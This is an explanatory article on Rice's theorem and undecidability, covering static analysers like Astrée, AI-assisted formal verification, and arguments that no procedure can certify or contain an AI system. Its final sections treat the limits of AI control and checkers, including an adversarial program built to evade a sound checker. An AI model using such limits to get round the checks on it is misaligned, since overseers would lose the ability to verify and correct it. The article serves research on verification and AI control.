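# Rice's theorem and the undecidability of semantic program properties

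## What the theorem says and how it is proved

Rice's theorem is a result in computability theory, the part of mathematical logic that studies which questions an algorithm can answer. It concerns questions about what programs do, such as whether a program ever returns a wrong result. According to the theorem, no algorithm can answer such a question correctly for every program, unless the answer is the same for all of them. The American logician Henry Gordon Rice proved it in his 1951 doctoral thesis at Syracuse University and published it in 1953. The theorem limits what tools that look for errors in code can do, and it has become part of a dispute over whether anyone could certify an AI program as safe.

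### Programs that may never stop

In the theorem, a program is a rule that turns an input into an output. Both can be whole numbers, since a computer stores any text or image as a number. Given an input, a program either stops after finitely many steps and returns an output, or runs forever and returns nothing.

It can be very hard to tell whether a program will stop or run forever. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, uses the example of a program that searches the even numbers above 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, an open problem in number theory, is that no such number exists. If the program is written to stop when it finds one, nobody knows whether it will stop, even though it is only a few lines long and easy to follow.

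The theorem applies to programs in a Turing-complete language, which can express every computation a computer could carry out with unlimited time and memory. Ordinary programming languages qualify if we ignore hardware limits. The proofs below rely on two features of such languages. A program is text, so one program can take another as input, and a program can run another program step by step as part of its own computation.

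The halting problem is the question of whether a given program ever stops on a given input. A yes-or-no question is decidable if a single algorithm stops with the correct answer in every case, and undecidable otherwise. The halting problem is undecidable. *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* (Hamkins and Nenu, 2024) presents the usual short proof roughly as follows.

Suppose a decider for the halting problem exists. Then we can use it to write a program q that takes the text of any program p as input. First q runs the decider to find out whether p would stop when given its own text. If the decider returns yes, q loops forever, and if it returns no, q stops. When q runs on its own text, it therefore loops forever if the decider returns "q stops", and stops if the decider returns "q never stops". The decider is wrong about q either way. The same argument applies to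 any supposed decider, so no decider for the halting problem can exist.

Textbooks usually credit this result to Alan Turing's 1936 paper, but Hamkins and Nenu found neither the halting problem nor the argument just given there. Turing designed his machines to run forever, printing the digits of a number. He proved that it is undecidable whether a program ever prints a particular symbol, a question that translates easily into the halting problem and back. Stephen Kleene published the self-referential argument in 1952, and the name "halting problem" comes from Martin Davis. Hamkins and Nenu still think it fair to give Turing qualified credit.

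A question is confirmable if some procedure eventually returns yes in every yes case and never returns yes in a no case, though it may run forever in a no case. (Textbooks call this "semi-decidable" or "recursively enumerable.") Whether a program halts is confirmable, because we can run the program and return yes if it stops. Whether it runs forever is not confirmable. If it were, we could alternate steps of the two confirming procedures until one returned yes. This would decide the halting problem, which is impossible.

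Some endless runs are nevertheless easy to spot. A program that returns to an earlier state, with the same memory contents and at the same instruction, will repeat the same steps forever, and Hamkins and Nenu point out that an observer can recognise this when it happens. The hard cases are programs like the Goldbach search, which may run forever without ever repeating a state.

### Semantic and nontrivial properties

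A semantic property of a program depends only on which outputs the program gives for which inputs, including where it gives none, and not on its text. If two programs return the same outputs for the same inputs and run forever on the same inputs, then either both have a given semantic property or neither does. Brossard (2026), in *A Constructive Proof of Rice's Theorem and the Halting Problem*, uses this condition as the definition.

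"Returns the square of its input" passes the test. One program may multiply n by n and another may add up n copies of n; both have the property, as does any other program with the same outputs. "Contains a loop" fails the test because only the second program uses a loop, even though both give the same outputs.

Swarthmore College's *Note on Rice's Theorem* lists "accepts some input within 100 steps" among the properties that are not semantic, although it looks like a fact about behaviour. (A program accepts an input when it stops and answers yes.) Suppose a program accepts an input after 50 steps, and we make it idle for 1,000 steps before it starts work. Its outputs stay the same, but it no longer accepts any input within 100 steps.

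A nontrivial property is one that some programs have and others lack. "Returns at most one output for each input" is trivial, because every program has it, and a decider for it need only print "yes". With these two terms the theorem fits on a line:

> No nontrivial semantic property of programs is decidable.

Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, stated the theorem in terms of sets of numbers instead. The outputs a program returns across all possible inputs form a recursively enumerable set, and every recursively enumerable set comes from some program in this way. A program that never returns anything yields the empty set. Rice calls a family of such sets a "class", which amounts to a property that a set may have. A class is "completely recursive" when an algorithm can decide, from any program, whether the program's set of outputs belongs to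 the class. The theorem appears as the corollary that no class is completely recursive except the class of all recursively enumerable sets and the empty class.

Later courses, such as Mascagni's *A Universal Program (4)*, often describe each of these sets as the set of inputs on which some program halts. But a set of outputs or inputs records less than a program's full behaviour. "Returns only square numbers" is a property of the set of outputs, whereas "returns the square of its input" also depends on which output goes with which input. The modern statement covers both because it concerns the whole set of input-output pairs. That set is also recursively enumerable, so the modern wording differs less from Rice's than it appears to, and the proof that follows works for either version.

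### The proof

The proof is a reduction. It mechanically translates the halting problem into the question of whether a program has some property P. The translation preserves the answer, so solving the second problem would solve the first.

Let P be a nontrivial semantic property, and suppose it has a decider. Assume for now that a program that never halts on any input lacks P. Since P is nontrivial, some program b has it.

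Now take any program a and any input i, and suppose we want to know whether a halts on i. Write a new program t which, on an input n, does the following:

1. Run a on i, and throw away the result.
2. Run b on n, and return whatever b returns.

If a halts on i, then t gets past step 1 and gives the same output as b on every input, so it has P, because P is semantic. If a does not halt on i, then t never gets past step 1 on any input. It then behaves like the program that never halts, so it lacks P. Hence t has P exactly when a halts on i, and running the decider for P on the text of t would determine whether a halts on i. No algorithm can determine that for every a and i, so the decider for P cannot exist.

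The procedure writes the text of t by pasting the texts of a, i and b into a template, then passes that text to the decider. Both steps always finish. The procedure never runs t, because t may never stop.

For squaring, the construction looks like this:

```
t(n):
    run a on i
    return n × n
```

If a halts on i, t is a slow but correct squaring program. Otherwise t returns nothing and is not a squaring program. An algorithm that could decide whether any given program is a squaring program would therefore solve the halting problem.

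The assumption above fails for the property "never outputs 7", because a program that never halts outputs nothing and so has the property. The construction then fails too. Let b be the squaring program, which never outputs 7 because 7 is not a square. Then t never outputs 7, whether or not a halts on i. The decider always returns yes, so we can't use its answer to determine whether a halts on i.

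To handle "never outputs 7", we work with its negation, "outputs 7 for some input". The never-halting program lacks this second property, so the proof applies to the negation. We choose b to be a program that returns 7 on every input. Then t runs a on i and afterwards returns 7, so it outputs 7 exactly when a halts on i. Therefore no decider for "outputs 7 for some input" can exist. A decider for "never outputs 7" cannot exist either, because swapping its yes and no answers would give a decider for the negation. The same swap works for every property that the never-halting program has, which completes the proof.

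Brossard's proof avoids asking whether the never-halting program has the property, P. It starts with one program that has P and one that lacks it. From any polynomial equation, it builds two new programs that each search for a whole-number solution. If the first finds one, it then behaves like the program with P. If the second finds one, it then behaves like the program without P. So if the equation has a solution, a decider for P must return yes for the first and no for the second. If there is no solution, both search forever, and the decider must return the same answer for both because they behave identically. Comparing the two answers would therefore reveal whether the equation has a solution, and mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can do this for all polynomial equations. Brossard checked the proof in Rocq, software that verifies each logical step, taking the result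 about equations as given. The undecidability of the halting problem then follows as a special case of Rice's theorem, whereas the usual proof starts from it.

Rice also showed that the result for sets of outputs holds even if the decider only has to be right about programs that always halt. For example, let t be a program that, on input n, runs a on i for n steps and returns 7 if a has halted by then and 0 otherwise. Then t halts on every input, but it outputs 7 for some input exactly when a halts on i. The restriction does make some narrower questions decidable. If a program always halts, we can find out whether it returns 7 on input 3 by running it.

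### What running a program can confirm

"Outputs 7 for some input" and "never outputs 7" are both undecidable, but only the first can always be confirmed when it is true. To confirm it, we can run the program in rounds, where round k runs it on each input from 0 to k for k steps each. Trying the inputs one at a time could fail, because the program may run forever on input 0 and we would never reach input 1. If the program outputs 7 on input 12 after 3,000 steps, the output appears in round 3,000. If it never outputs 7, the rounds go on forever without giving an answer.

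No procedure can confirm the absence of a 7 for every program that never outputs one. If one could, running it alongside the rounds would decide whether a program ever outputs a 7, which Rice's theorem rules out. Rogaway (2012), in *Rice's Theorem*, states the theorem with this asymmetry: a nontrivial property is not confirmable if the never-halting program has it, and its negation is not confirmable if the never-halting program lacks it. Compliance with a prohibition is generally not confirmable, because the never-halting program does nothing and so breaks no prohibition. Pérez-Acle proves this for the rule that a program must never perform a forbidden operation. Watching the program will catch any violation, but no procedure confirms compliance for every program that complies.

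Rice's own proof relied on confirmability rather than directly on the halting problem. Rice showed that if a confirmable property holds of any output set, it holds of some finite set and of every recursively enumerable set that includes that finite set. It therefore holds of the set of all numbers. If a nontrivial property were decidable, both it and its negation would be confirmable, so both would hold of the set of all numbers, which is a contradiction.

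The Rice–Shapiro theorem describes exactly which semantic properties are confirmable. Rice had conjectured the answer for sets, and Hoyrup (2015), in *A Rice-like theorem for primitive recursive functions*, credits the theorem to a 1956 paper by Norman Shapiro. A property is confirmable exactly when an algorithm can list finite tables of inputs and outputs such that a program has the property if and only if its behaviour includes at least one of the tables. For "outputs 7 for some input", each table has a single entry: input 0 gives 7, input 1 gives 7, and so on. No finite table guarantees that a program halts on every input, so that property is not confirmable. As Hoyrup puts the theorem, a procedure that has the program's code can confirm only what it could have confirmed from the outputs alone. For programs that always halt, however, the code adds one usable piece of information, an upper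 bound on the length of the shortest program with that behaviour, as Hoyrup and Rojas (2014) showed in *On the information carried by programs about the objects they compute*.

A property is decidable exactly when both it and its negation are confirmable, which gives the following picture for the examples so far.

| Property | Semantic? | Confirmable? | Negation confirmable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs 7 for some input | Yes | Yes | No |
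| Never outputs 7 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Halts on every input | Yes | No | No |
| Returns the square of its input | Yes | No | No |
| Contains a loop | No | Yes | Yes |
| Accepts some input within 100 steps | No | Yes | Yes |

### What the theorem leaves open

The last two rows of the table lie outside the theorem, and both properties are decidable. Reading a program's text shows whether it contains a loop. In 100 steps, a program can read at most 100 input symbols, so we can check whether it accepts some input in that time by trying all the finitely many possibilities. Some other properties outside the theorem are undecidable. Whether a program ever reaches its last line isn't a semantic property, because it depends on how the author arranged the text, but a decider for it would solve the halting problem. A program that runs a on i and then has one more line reaches that line exactly when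 a halts on i.

The theorem also leaves every individual program open to analysis, because it concerns only methods that must work for all programs. Directly after stating it, Rice wrote, "Of course there will exist special methods for particular functions." For example, a one-line proof shows that the program that returns n × n never outputs 7, and the same proof covers every program that ends by squaring a whole number. Nor does the theorem prevent a mathematician from proving that the Goldbach search runs forever. The course notes *Rice's theorem* call the task of telling what a program does from its source code "either trivial or impossible", but this is true only if the task requires a perfect verdict on every program. The notes add that the analysers in everyday use miss some errors and report others that aren't there.

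## How program analysers work despite the theorem

Suppose we want a tool that reads any program and approves it only if it never crashes. (Never crashing is a semantic property if we count a crash as a possible output.) Ideally the tool would always stop with a verdict, never approve a program that can crash, and never reject one that can't. Rice's theorem rules out a tool that does all three. A tool can do any two if it gives up the third, and practical tools differ in which one they give up.

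### Which one to give up

A tool can avoid wrong verdicts if it is allowed to run forever on some programs. It can try the program on more and more inputs, looking for a crash, while also searching for a proof that no crash can happen, and report whichever it finds first. But no procedure can confirm the absence of crashes for every program that never crashes, so on some safe programs the search never ends, and a user who is still waiting can't tell whether a verdict will come.

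A tool that always stops and never rejects a safe program has to approve some unsafe ones. Ordinary testing works this way. We run the program on a thousand inputs, with a time limit for each, and approve it if none causes a crash. Every crash we find is real, but we miss any that would happen on inputs we didn't try. Some tools that read code without running it also miss errors by design. The École Normale Supérieure's web page *The Astrée Static Analyzer* describes tools that look for only some kinds of error or report only the most probable ones. These tools are useful for finding bugs, but they can't show that there are none.

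The third option is a sound checker, which never approves a program that lacks the required property. If it always stops, it must reject some programs that have the property. Such a rejection, or a warning about an error that can't happen, is a false alarm. A tool that rejects every program is sound, so the difficulty is keeping false alarms rare. Designers can remove any particular false alarm, for instance by adding the program to a list of exceptions once someone has proved it safe. They can't remove all of them, because if a tool wrongly rejected only finitely many programs, adding those programs to the list would turn it into a decider.

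### Abstract interpretation

Static analysis draws conclusions about a program's behaviour from its code, without running it. In 1977 Patrick Cousot and Radhia Cousot published abstract interpretation, a general theory of how to do this soundly. The analyser works through the program's instructions, tracking a set of possible values for each variable instead of a single value. Each set must contain every value the variable could have at that point in any run, and it may contain others. If no value in the set would cause an error, that error cannot occur there in any run. If some value would, the analyser gives a warning, which may be a false alarm.

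The simplest sets are intervals, which record only a smallest and a largest value. Take this program:

```
x = any whole number from 1 to 10
y = x
d = y − x + 1
r = 100 / d
```

Since y equals x, d is always 1 and the division is safe. An analyser that uses only intervals cannot prove this. It records that x and y both lie between 1 and 10, but not that they are equal, so it must allow for cases such as y = 1 and x = 10. The range it computes for y − x is therefore −9 to 9.

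| Expression | True values | Intervals only | Intervals plus "y = x" |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 to 10 | 1 to 10 | 1 to 10 |
| y | 1 to 10 | 1 to 10 | 1 to 10 |
| y − x | 0 | −9 to 9 | 0 |
| d | 1 | −8 to 10 | 1 |

The interval from −8 to 10 contains 0, so the analyser warns of a division by zero that can't happen. An analyser that also records that y = x gets the exact value of d and gives no warning.

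Recording relations between variables takes more computation. *The ASTRÉE Analyzer* (Cousot, Cousot and colleagues, 2005) describes a method called octagons, which records limits on the sum and difference of each pair of variables. In the example, it would record that y − x is at most 0 and at least 0. The running time grows with the cube of the number of variables, and a large control program can have 10,000 variables, which would require about a trillion steps. ASTRÉE therefore sorts the variables into many small groups and records relations only within each group. This keeps the running time manageable, but a false alarm can return if two related variables are in different groups.

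Loops are harder, because the analyser has to cover every pass through them. Consider a program that counts to a million:

```
i = 0
while i < 1000000:
    i = i + 1
```

The analyser needs an interval that contains every value i has when the program reaches the test in the second line. On the first visit i is 0. After one pass the interval is 0 to 1, after two it is 0 to 2, and the analyser would need a million passes before the interval stopped growing. If the loop had no limit, the interval would grow forever and the analysis would never stop.

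Widening solves this by replacing the upper end of an interval with infinity when it grows from one pass to the next. Here 0 to 1 becomes 0 to infinity, and the analyser then checks whether another pass could add anything new. Only values from 0 to 999,999 pass the loop test, and adding 1 to them gives 1 to 1,000,000. Those values and the starting value 0 are already in the interval, so the analyser can stop. It can then replace infinity with the calculated limit of 1,000,000, a step called narrowing. The program leaves the loop only when i is at least 1,000,000, so the analyser concludes that i is exactly 1,000,000 afterwards.

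Each end of an interval can jump to infinity only once, so the analysis stops on every loop, even one that runs forever. But narrowing can't always undo the overshoot. Suppose i starts at 0 and a loop that runs forever adds 1 to i only while i is below 100. The true values are 0 to 100, but after widening the interval also includes values above 100. The loop leaves those values unchanged, so narrowing can't remove them. An analyser can avoid this by trying limits from a list, such as 100, before it jumps to infinity. Blanchet, Cousot and colleagues (2007) use this refinement, called widening with thresholds, in *A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software*.

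### Astrée and the Airbus A340

The analyser in both papers is Astrée, which the Cousots and their colleagues began building at the École Normale Supérieure in 2001. In November 2003 it proved that the primary flight-control software of the Airbus A340 has no run-time errors, such as dividing by zero, reading past the end of an array or producing a number too large to store. The program has 132,000 lines of C, according to the École Normale Supérieure. The analysis took 1 hour and 20 minutes on an ordinary PC, with no human help during the run and no false alarms.

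General-purpose analysers typically raise false alarms on 10 to 20 percent of the basic operations in a C program, according to the same page. Someone has to examine each alarm to work out whether the error can happen. Blanchet and colleagues estimate that even a 5 percent rate would mean several person-years of work for a program of a few hundred thousand lines.

Astrée produces few false warnings because it specialises in one family of programs. Flight-control programs repeat a fixed cycle of reading the sensors, computing the outputs, sending them and waiting for the next clock tick. They do not request extra memory while running, and their functions never call themselves. Astrée's developers started with a program that had run for ten years without a run-time error, so they could assume that nearly every warning was false. They traced warnings back to where the analysis had lost information,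 improved the analyser there and ran it again, until few or no warnings were left.

One of these improvements relied on a theorem from outside computer science. Control programs often smooth sensor readings with a formula that combines the latest reading with the two previous results. The results stay within limits, but an analyser cannot prove this with intervals or octagons. Cousot and colleagues added ellipses to the kinds of set that Astrée can use, and thought that no automatic method of refinement would have found the ellipses.

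The proof also depends on what the engineers tell the analyser about the range of values each aircraft sensor can send and the longest time the program will run. Without a time limit, Astrée would have to warn that a variable counting clock ticks could eventually grow too large to store.

Astrée later analysed larger programs from a second family. Cousot and colleagues report that three versions, of 70,000, 226,000 and 400,000 lines, took 46 minutes, 3 hours 57 minutes and 11 hours 48 minutes, again without false alarms. A new program usually produces some false alarms at first. In *Experimental Assessment of Astrée on Safety-Critical Avionics Software*, the Airbus engineers Souyris and Delmas describe a small number that users have to bring down to zero. Programs outside the family are harder still. A successor, AstréeA, analyses avionics software in which several processes run at once.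 After four years of work, it could analyse a program of 1.6 million lines, but "with many alarms", according to *INS*, a project summary from the French research funding agency ANR.

The A340 result covers only run-time errors. Proving that the software flies the aircraft correctly would require a specification, a precise statement of what the program must or must not do. Blanchet and colleagues chose run-time errors partly because an analyser can determine from the code alone what counts as one.

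### Restricting the programs

A programming language can also include a sound check in its rules. In a language with a type system, every expression has a type, such as number or text, and the compiler rejects any program that might add a number to a piece of text. This check always stops because it examines the program's text and does not try to predict every run. It also has false alarms. For example, a program might run the Goldbach search and then, if the search ever ends, add 1 to the word "cat". If Goldbach's conjecture is true, the faulty addition never happens, but the type checker still rejects the program, though few programmers would need such a program.

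Some languages go further and allow only loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before the loop starts. Every program in such a language halts, so nobody needs a checker for halting. But the language is not Turing-complete, so some computations cannot be written in it. Other questions, such as whether a program outputs 7 for some input, are still undecidable.

eBPF, a feature of the Linux operating system, combines restrictions with static analysis. It lets users load small programs into the kernel, the core of the operating system, where one bad memory access could crash the machine or expose private data. Before a program runs, a verifier works through its possible paths and tracks the range of values each variable can have. It rejects the program unless it can show that every memory access is within bounds and that the program will finish. It also rejects any program that would require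 it to examine more than a million instructions, so the verifier itself always stops. Programmers sometimes have to add an otherwise unnecessary check to get their program accepted.

The verifier is itself a program, and it can have bugs even when the method it implements is sound. In 2020 the security researcher Manfred Paul found that it calculated some ranges wrongly, and he used the error at a hacking contest to take full control of a Linux machine.

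Model checking applies to systems that can be in only finitely many states. Two traffic lights that can each be red, amber or green have nine possible combinations. To find out whether both can ever be green at once, a model checker starts from the initial combination and follows every possible change until no new combinations appear. This search always ends with the right answer, and if both lights can be green at once, it also gives the sequence of changes that leads there. Rice's theorem doesn't apply, because a system with a fixed, finite number of states isn't Turing-complete.

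The number of states can double with every added bit of memory, so engineers often check a simplified model of a program instead of the program. Blanchet and colleagues rejected this approach for flight-control code because someone would have to build the model by hand. A model that leaves out something the program can do may pass a check that the program would fail.

### Asking for a proof

Another approach is to make the programmer prove that a program is safe. George Necula and Peter Lee developed this idea, called proof-carrying code, in the 1990s. The programmer sends the program with a formal proof that it obeys certain safety rules, and the receiving machine runs it only if the proof is valid. Checking is mechanical and always stops, because the machine only has to confirm that each step follows from earlier ones. The check doesn't depend on whether the programmer is trustworthy or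 how the proof was found.

Pérez-Acle points out that the search for a proof may never end, even though checking any one candidate is quick. In any given sound system, some safe programs have no proof. If they all had one, trying every possible text as a proof would eventually confirm every safe program, which is impossible.

Until recently, the main practical obstacle was the amount of expert work. The best-known example is seL4, a small operating system kernel whose developers proved that its code meets its specification. The proof took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines for 8,700 lines of C, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). Language models have since taken over much of this work. Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that proofs suit them well because if a model makes something up, the checker rejects the invalid proof and the model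 has to try again.

In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported proofs for 123 open-source libraries, which its model Claude wrote in a project with the company Theorem. The libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that searches for crashes by running software on many generated inputs. The proof checker Rocq accepted proofs that 239 of the OSS-Fuzz test programs, once compiled, exit normally on every input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. There are more than 2^500,000,000 such inputs, too many to test individually. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reported that the work took a few weeks.

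This is far faster than seL4, but the two projects proved different things. The seL4 proof shows that the kernel does what its specification requires, whereas a library can pass Anthropic's test and still return wrong answers. Claude had to fix bugs in some libraries before it could prove anything, and it found no proof for some other test programs.

The proofs also rest on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running one thread of instructions with a fixed amount of memory, but Anthropic acknowledges that "most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM". Leip (2026) quotes this remark in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* and illustrates the difference with a standard routine for comparing two pieces of text, which takes 14 instructions in the RISC-V version and 316 in the x86 version that Leip's team had to analyse. The team nevertheless proved how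 a complete x86 program behaves under Linux, assuming one specific processor and several other conditions.

AI systems have also proved properties well beyond the absence of crashes. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind's agents proved security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal, including the secrecy of the handshake that sets up a conversation. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which a computer checked. But the result depends on about 26,000 lines that define the security properties and the behaviour of the processor, and a proof checker can't check whether those definitions are right. Tolmach and Klaus, who work at a verification company, argue in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that choosing the specification and the model of the system has become the bottleneck now that proofs are easy to produce.

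Anthropic's proofs are about the libraries, not how Claude behaves. Rocq would have accepted the same proofs from any author, so a valid proof is no evidence that the author is safe or trustworthy. To prove something similar about Claude, someone would first have to write a specification of what Claude must or must not do.

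## The argument that no procedure can certify AI programs as safe

Suppose someone did write that specification, giving "harms humans" an exact meaning in a programming language. In *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) argue that even then, no procedure could reliably contain a superintelligence, a machine smarter than the best human minds in practically every field. The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published a version of the paper in 2021, and writers on both sides of the dispute have built on it.

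### The harming problem

In the paper's model, a machine runs a program R on an input D, which describes the state of the world, and acts on the world according to the output. The harming problem is to decide whether running R on D will harm humans. A controller must allow harmless runs and block the others, so it has to solve this problem.

The proof is a reduction from the halting problem, much like the proof of Rice's theorem. For any program T and input I, consider this program:

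```
HaltHarm(T, I):
    run T on I
    harm humans
```

The second line stands for an explicit procedure that does harm and then finishes. Running T on I harms nobody because it is only a calculation, cut off from the outside world. HaltHarm therefore does harm exactly when T halts on I. An algorithm that solved the harming problem for every program and input would also solve the halting problem, so no such algorithm exists.

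Alfonseca and colleagues add that Rice's theorem makes "displays superintelligence" undecidable too, so we might not even know when a superintelligence had arrived.

### One program, many inputs

So far the result concerns a procedure that has to work for every program. A developer with only one AI to control could object that other programs don't matter. To answer this objection, the paper also assumes that a superintelligence can simulate any program and that one of the operations available to it harms humans.

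An interpreter U reads the text of another program and carries out its instructions, including any harmful ones. If we give U the text of HaltHarm together with T and I, it does harm exactly when T halts on I. So even for this one fixed program, no algorithm can decide for every input whether it will do harm. A gatekeeper who vets requests to a single system can therefore face an undecidable problem even if they know its code perfectly.

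The problem is undecidable only because there are infinitely many possible inputs. For one program and one input, either the algorithm that always prints "yes" or the one that always prints "no" is correct, though we may not know which. Whether U is safe on all inputs is also a single question, and it is easy to answer. U is not safe, because it will carry out a plain instruction to do harm.

The argument also requires a machine that will run an arbitrary calculation and then do harm if the calculation ends. Being able to simulate every program doesn't guarantee this behavior. If we alter U so that it skips every instruction to harm humans and goes on to the next one, it can still perform any calculation, but it harms nobody on any input.

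In practice, harm seldom comes from a single instruction that a designer could delete. An innocent-looking answer may do harm once somebody acts on it. Harm is therefore hard to specify and prevent, but not because of the halting problem.

### Blocking when in doubt

Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable if some control strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict harm "and allows it otherwise". A controller that blocks every run prevents all harm without any calculation, but it doesn't count as containment under this definition because it also blocks harmless runs. A sound checker that blocks whenever it is in doubt doesn't count either. The proof rules out only a controller that blocks every harmful run and allows every harmless one, so the paper's title is stronger than its result.

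The paper replies that such a cautious controller would make a superintelligence useless. Isolating it completely would mean giving up its benefits. The paper says formal verification works only for highly restricted programs and inputs, such as those in train scheduling, whereas people would want a superintelligence to work on epidemics, poverty and climate change. The superintelligence would be written in a Turing-complete language and take the state of the world as its input.

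This may be right, but Rice's theorem doesn't determine how many useful programs a cautious checker must reject. A sound checker must reject infinitely many harmless programs, but these need not include any that people want to run. A program can also be analyzable even if its language is Turing-complete. Astrée, for example, checked Airbus software written in C without a single false alarm.

To show how hard prediction can be, the paper describes busy beavers, programs that write as many symbols as possible for their size before halting. In 2016 there were still about 40 candidates with only five internal states that nobody had proved to run forever. The authors thought it reasonable to assume that inspecting a superintelligence would be harder. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled all the five-state cases with a computer-checked proof, even though the general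 busy beaver problem is undecidable.

The paper's closing discussion claims less than its title. The authors write that we already run billions of programs without any formal guarantee, and that for practical purposes we are confident these programs won't start a nuclear war. They doubt that we could be as confident about a superintelligence, but they accept that computability theory can't answer that question.

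### Arbitrary programs and actual ones

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, is a prominent advocate of the view that nobody can fully control advanced AI. But in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), he notes that Alfonseca and colleagues prove their result "only for arbitrary programs". He accepts that people can completely verify a program that plays tic-tac-toe. He also accepts that, in theory, developers could design a particular AI to have the safety properties they want, and so never have to judge an arbitrary one.

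Yampolskiy replies that in practice we will probably face an arbitrary AI anyway, and offers a rough calculation. A leading machine-learning conference draws more than 10,000 people, and a safety workshop there draws perhaps 100, so about 1 percent of researchers work on safety. Even if they are ten times as productive, they have only about a 9 percent chance of building the first general AI. That leaves a 91 percent chance that its builders will not have designed it for safety from the start.

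The calculation uses "arbitrary" in a different sense from Rice's theorem, where it means that a method must give the right answer for every possible program. A careless developer still produces one particular program, and the theorem doesn't determine whether that program can be proved safe or how hard a proof would be to find. Carelessness may well make a program harder to analyse, but that claim needs separate evidence. The paper also calls safety "the most non-trivial property possible", but nontriviality has no degrees, so "outputs 7 for some input" is just as nontrivial.

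The size of the stakes is a better reason to insist on exact guarantees. Yampolskiy writes that where human survival is at risk, "there is no such thing as partial safety". An earlier paper, *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019), likewise concludes that AI can be made safer but not 100 percent safe. But if the specification is right, a sound checker's only mistakes are rejections of safe programs, so the safety it offers isn't partial.

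### Traits that depend on how a machine works

Rice's theorem covers only semantic properties, and safety might not be one. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, argues that traits such as "contained" and "moral" may depend on how a machine reaches its outputs. For example, a program could write a dangerous secret into its memory, erase it, and then do its ordinary work. Its outputs would match those of a program that never touches the secret, but anyone watching its memory could learn the secret. If containment forbids this, it is not a semantic property. Fox grants that if only outputs count, as Alfonseca and colleagues assume, containment is semantic and therefore undecidable.

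Fox argues that whether a program is moral can depend on its speed. Fox describes a self-driving bus with twenty schoolchildren on board and less than a second to choose between going over a cliff, hitting a cyclist and hitting a car. A program that always finds the right answer but takes an hour would be useless here. Two programs with identical outputs could therefore differ in whether they are moral. Similarly, Fox argues that people would have thought ChatGPT less intelligent if it had needed a year for every reply.

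The objection is correct, but a property can fall outside Rice's theorem and still be undecidable. For example, Fox proves that adding finitely many programs as exceptions to an undecidable semantic property produces a property that is no longer semantic but is still undecidable.

Natural versions of the disputed traits can also be undecidable. Suppose a program is contained if it never outputs a certain secret file or copies it anywhere in memory. Let t be a program that runs program a on input i without touching the file, and then outputs the file. Then t is contained exactly when a never halts on i, so no algorithm can decide containment either. The reduction works whenever a program can carry out a long calculation without breaking the rules and then break one.

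Whether a program always answers within one second is decidable, as is whether it accepts some input within 100 steps. If the time limit grows with the length of the input, the question can be undecidable. Suppose a program, given an input of length n, runs a on i for n steps. If a has halted by then, the program loops forever. Otherwise it answers at once. If the limit leaves time for those n steps, the program meets it on every input exactly when a never halts on i.

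### Rules about visible actions

An AI agent may send messages or change files for as long as it runs, and it may never return a final output. Pérez-Acle extends the impossibility result to such programs. In the model, an observer sees each forbidden operation, each published value and each answer, in order, but not the program's internal steps or how long they take. Under a rule about visible behaviour, any two programs that look the same to this observer must both pass or both fail.

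Any such rule that permits some programs and forbids others must give a verdict on the silent program, which runs forever and never visibly does anything. Some program q gets the opposite verdict. For any program a and input i, we can write a new program that runs a on i out of the observer's sight and then behaves like q. If a never halts on i, the new program looks the same as the silent one and gets the same verdict. If a halts on i, it looks the same as q and gets the opposite verdict. A decider for the rule would therefore solve the halting problem.

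The same construction shows that no procedure can confirm the silent program's verdict, whether safe or unsafe, for every program that shares it. The argument answers part of Fox's objection, because a leak through a channel that someone watches is a visible action even if the final output is harmless. It does not cover rules about running time or about memory that the observer can't see.

Pérez-Acle also works out which of these rules we can confirm. The result is a counterpart to the Rice–Shapiro theorem that uses finite records of visible behaviour instead of tables of inputs and outputs.

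Observing a program can confirm neither that it follows a confidentiality rule nor that it breaks one. Suppose a program receives one of two secrets, and its published report must be the same for both. Given the first secret, it publishes a 0 immediately. Given the second, it runs program a on input i and publishes a 0 only if a halts. If a never halts, the reports differ and the program has broken the rule, but an observer can't tell a missing 0 from a late one. A rule that a program must answer every request has the same problem, because no finite record covers all possible requests and an observer can never tell an endless wait from a slow reply.

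Pérez-Acle describes, for any sound checker of a prohibition, a safe program that the checker can never approve. The program searches for the checker's approval of its own text and performs the forbidden operation if it finds that approval. A sound checker can't approve such a program, so the search never ends and the program never performs the operation. The program is only slightly longer than the checker, because it is a copy of the checker plus a few instructions. An adversary could write it, but it is unlikely to arise by accident. Pérez-Acle says that the theorems concern the worst case and give no probability that a deployed agent will do harm.

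Hasan (2026) argues in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* that any fixed sound verifier must fail to certify some compliant cases because they contain too much information. The proof shows only that the verifier can't prove that a case both complies and is that complex, which leaves open whether it could certify compliance alone.

### Finite machines and self-modification

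Every real computer has a finite memory, so the undecidability argument may seem not to apply to real AI programs. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, tries to answer this objection with a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot published in 1950. Trakhtenbrot proved that no procedure can confirm every logical statement that holds in all finite structures. A finite structure is a finite collection of objects with relations between them, such as a set of computers and the links that connect them.

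The proof is another reduction from the halting problem. For any program a and input i, we can write a statement that describes a complete run of a on i, using one object for each moment and each memory cell. Some finite structure satisfies this statement exactly when a halts on i. The statement's negation therefore holds in all finite structures exactly when a never halts on i, and no procedure can confirm that a program never halts in every case where this is true.

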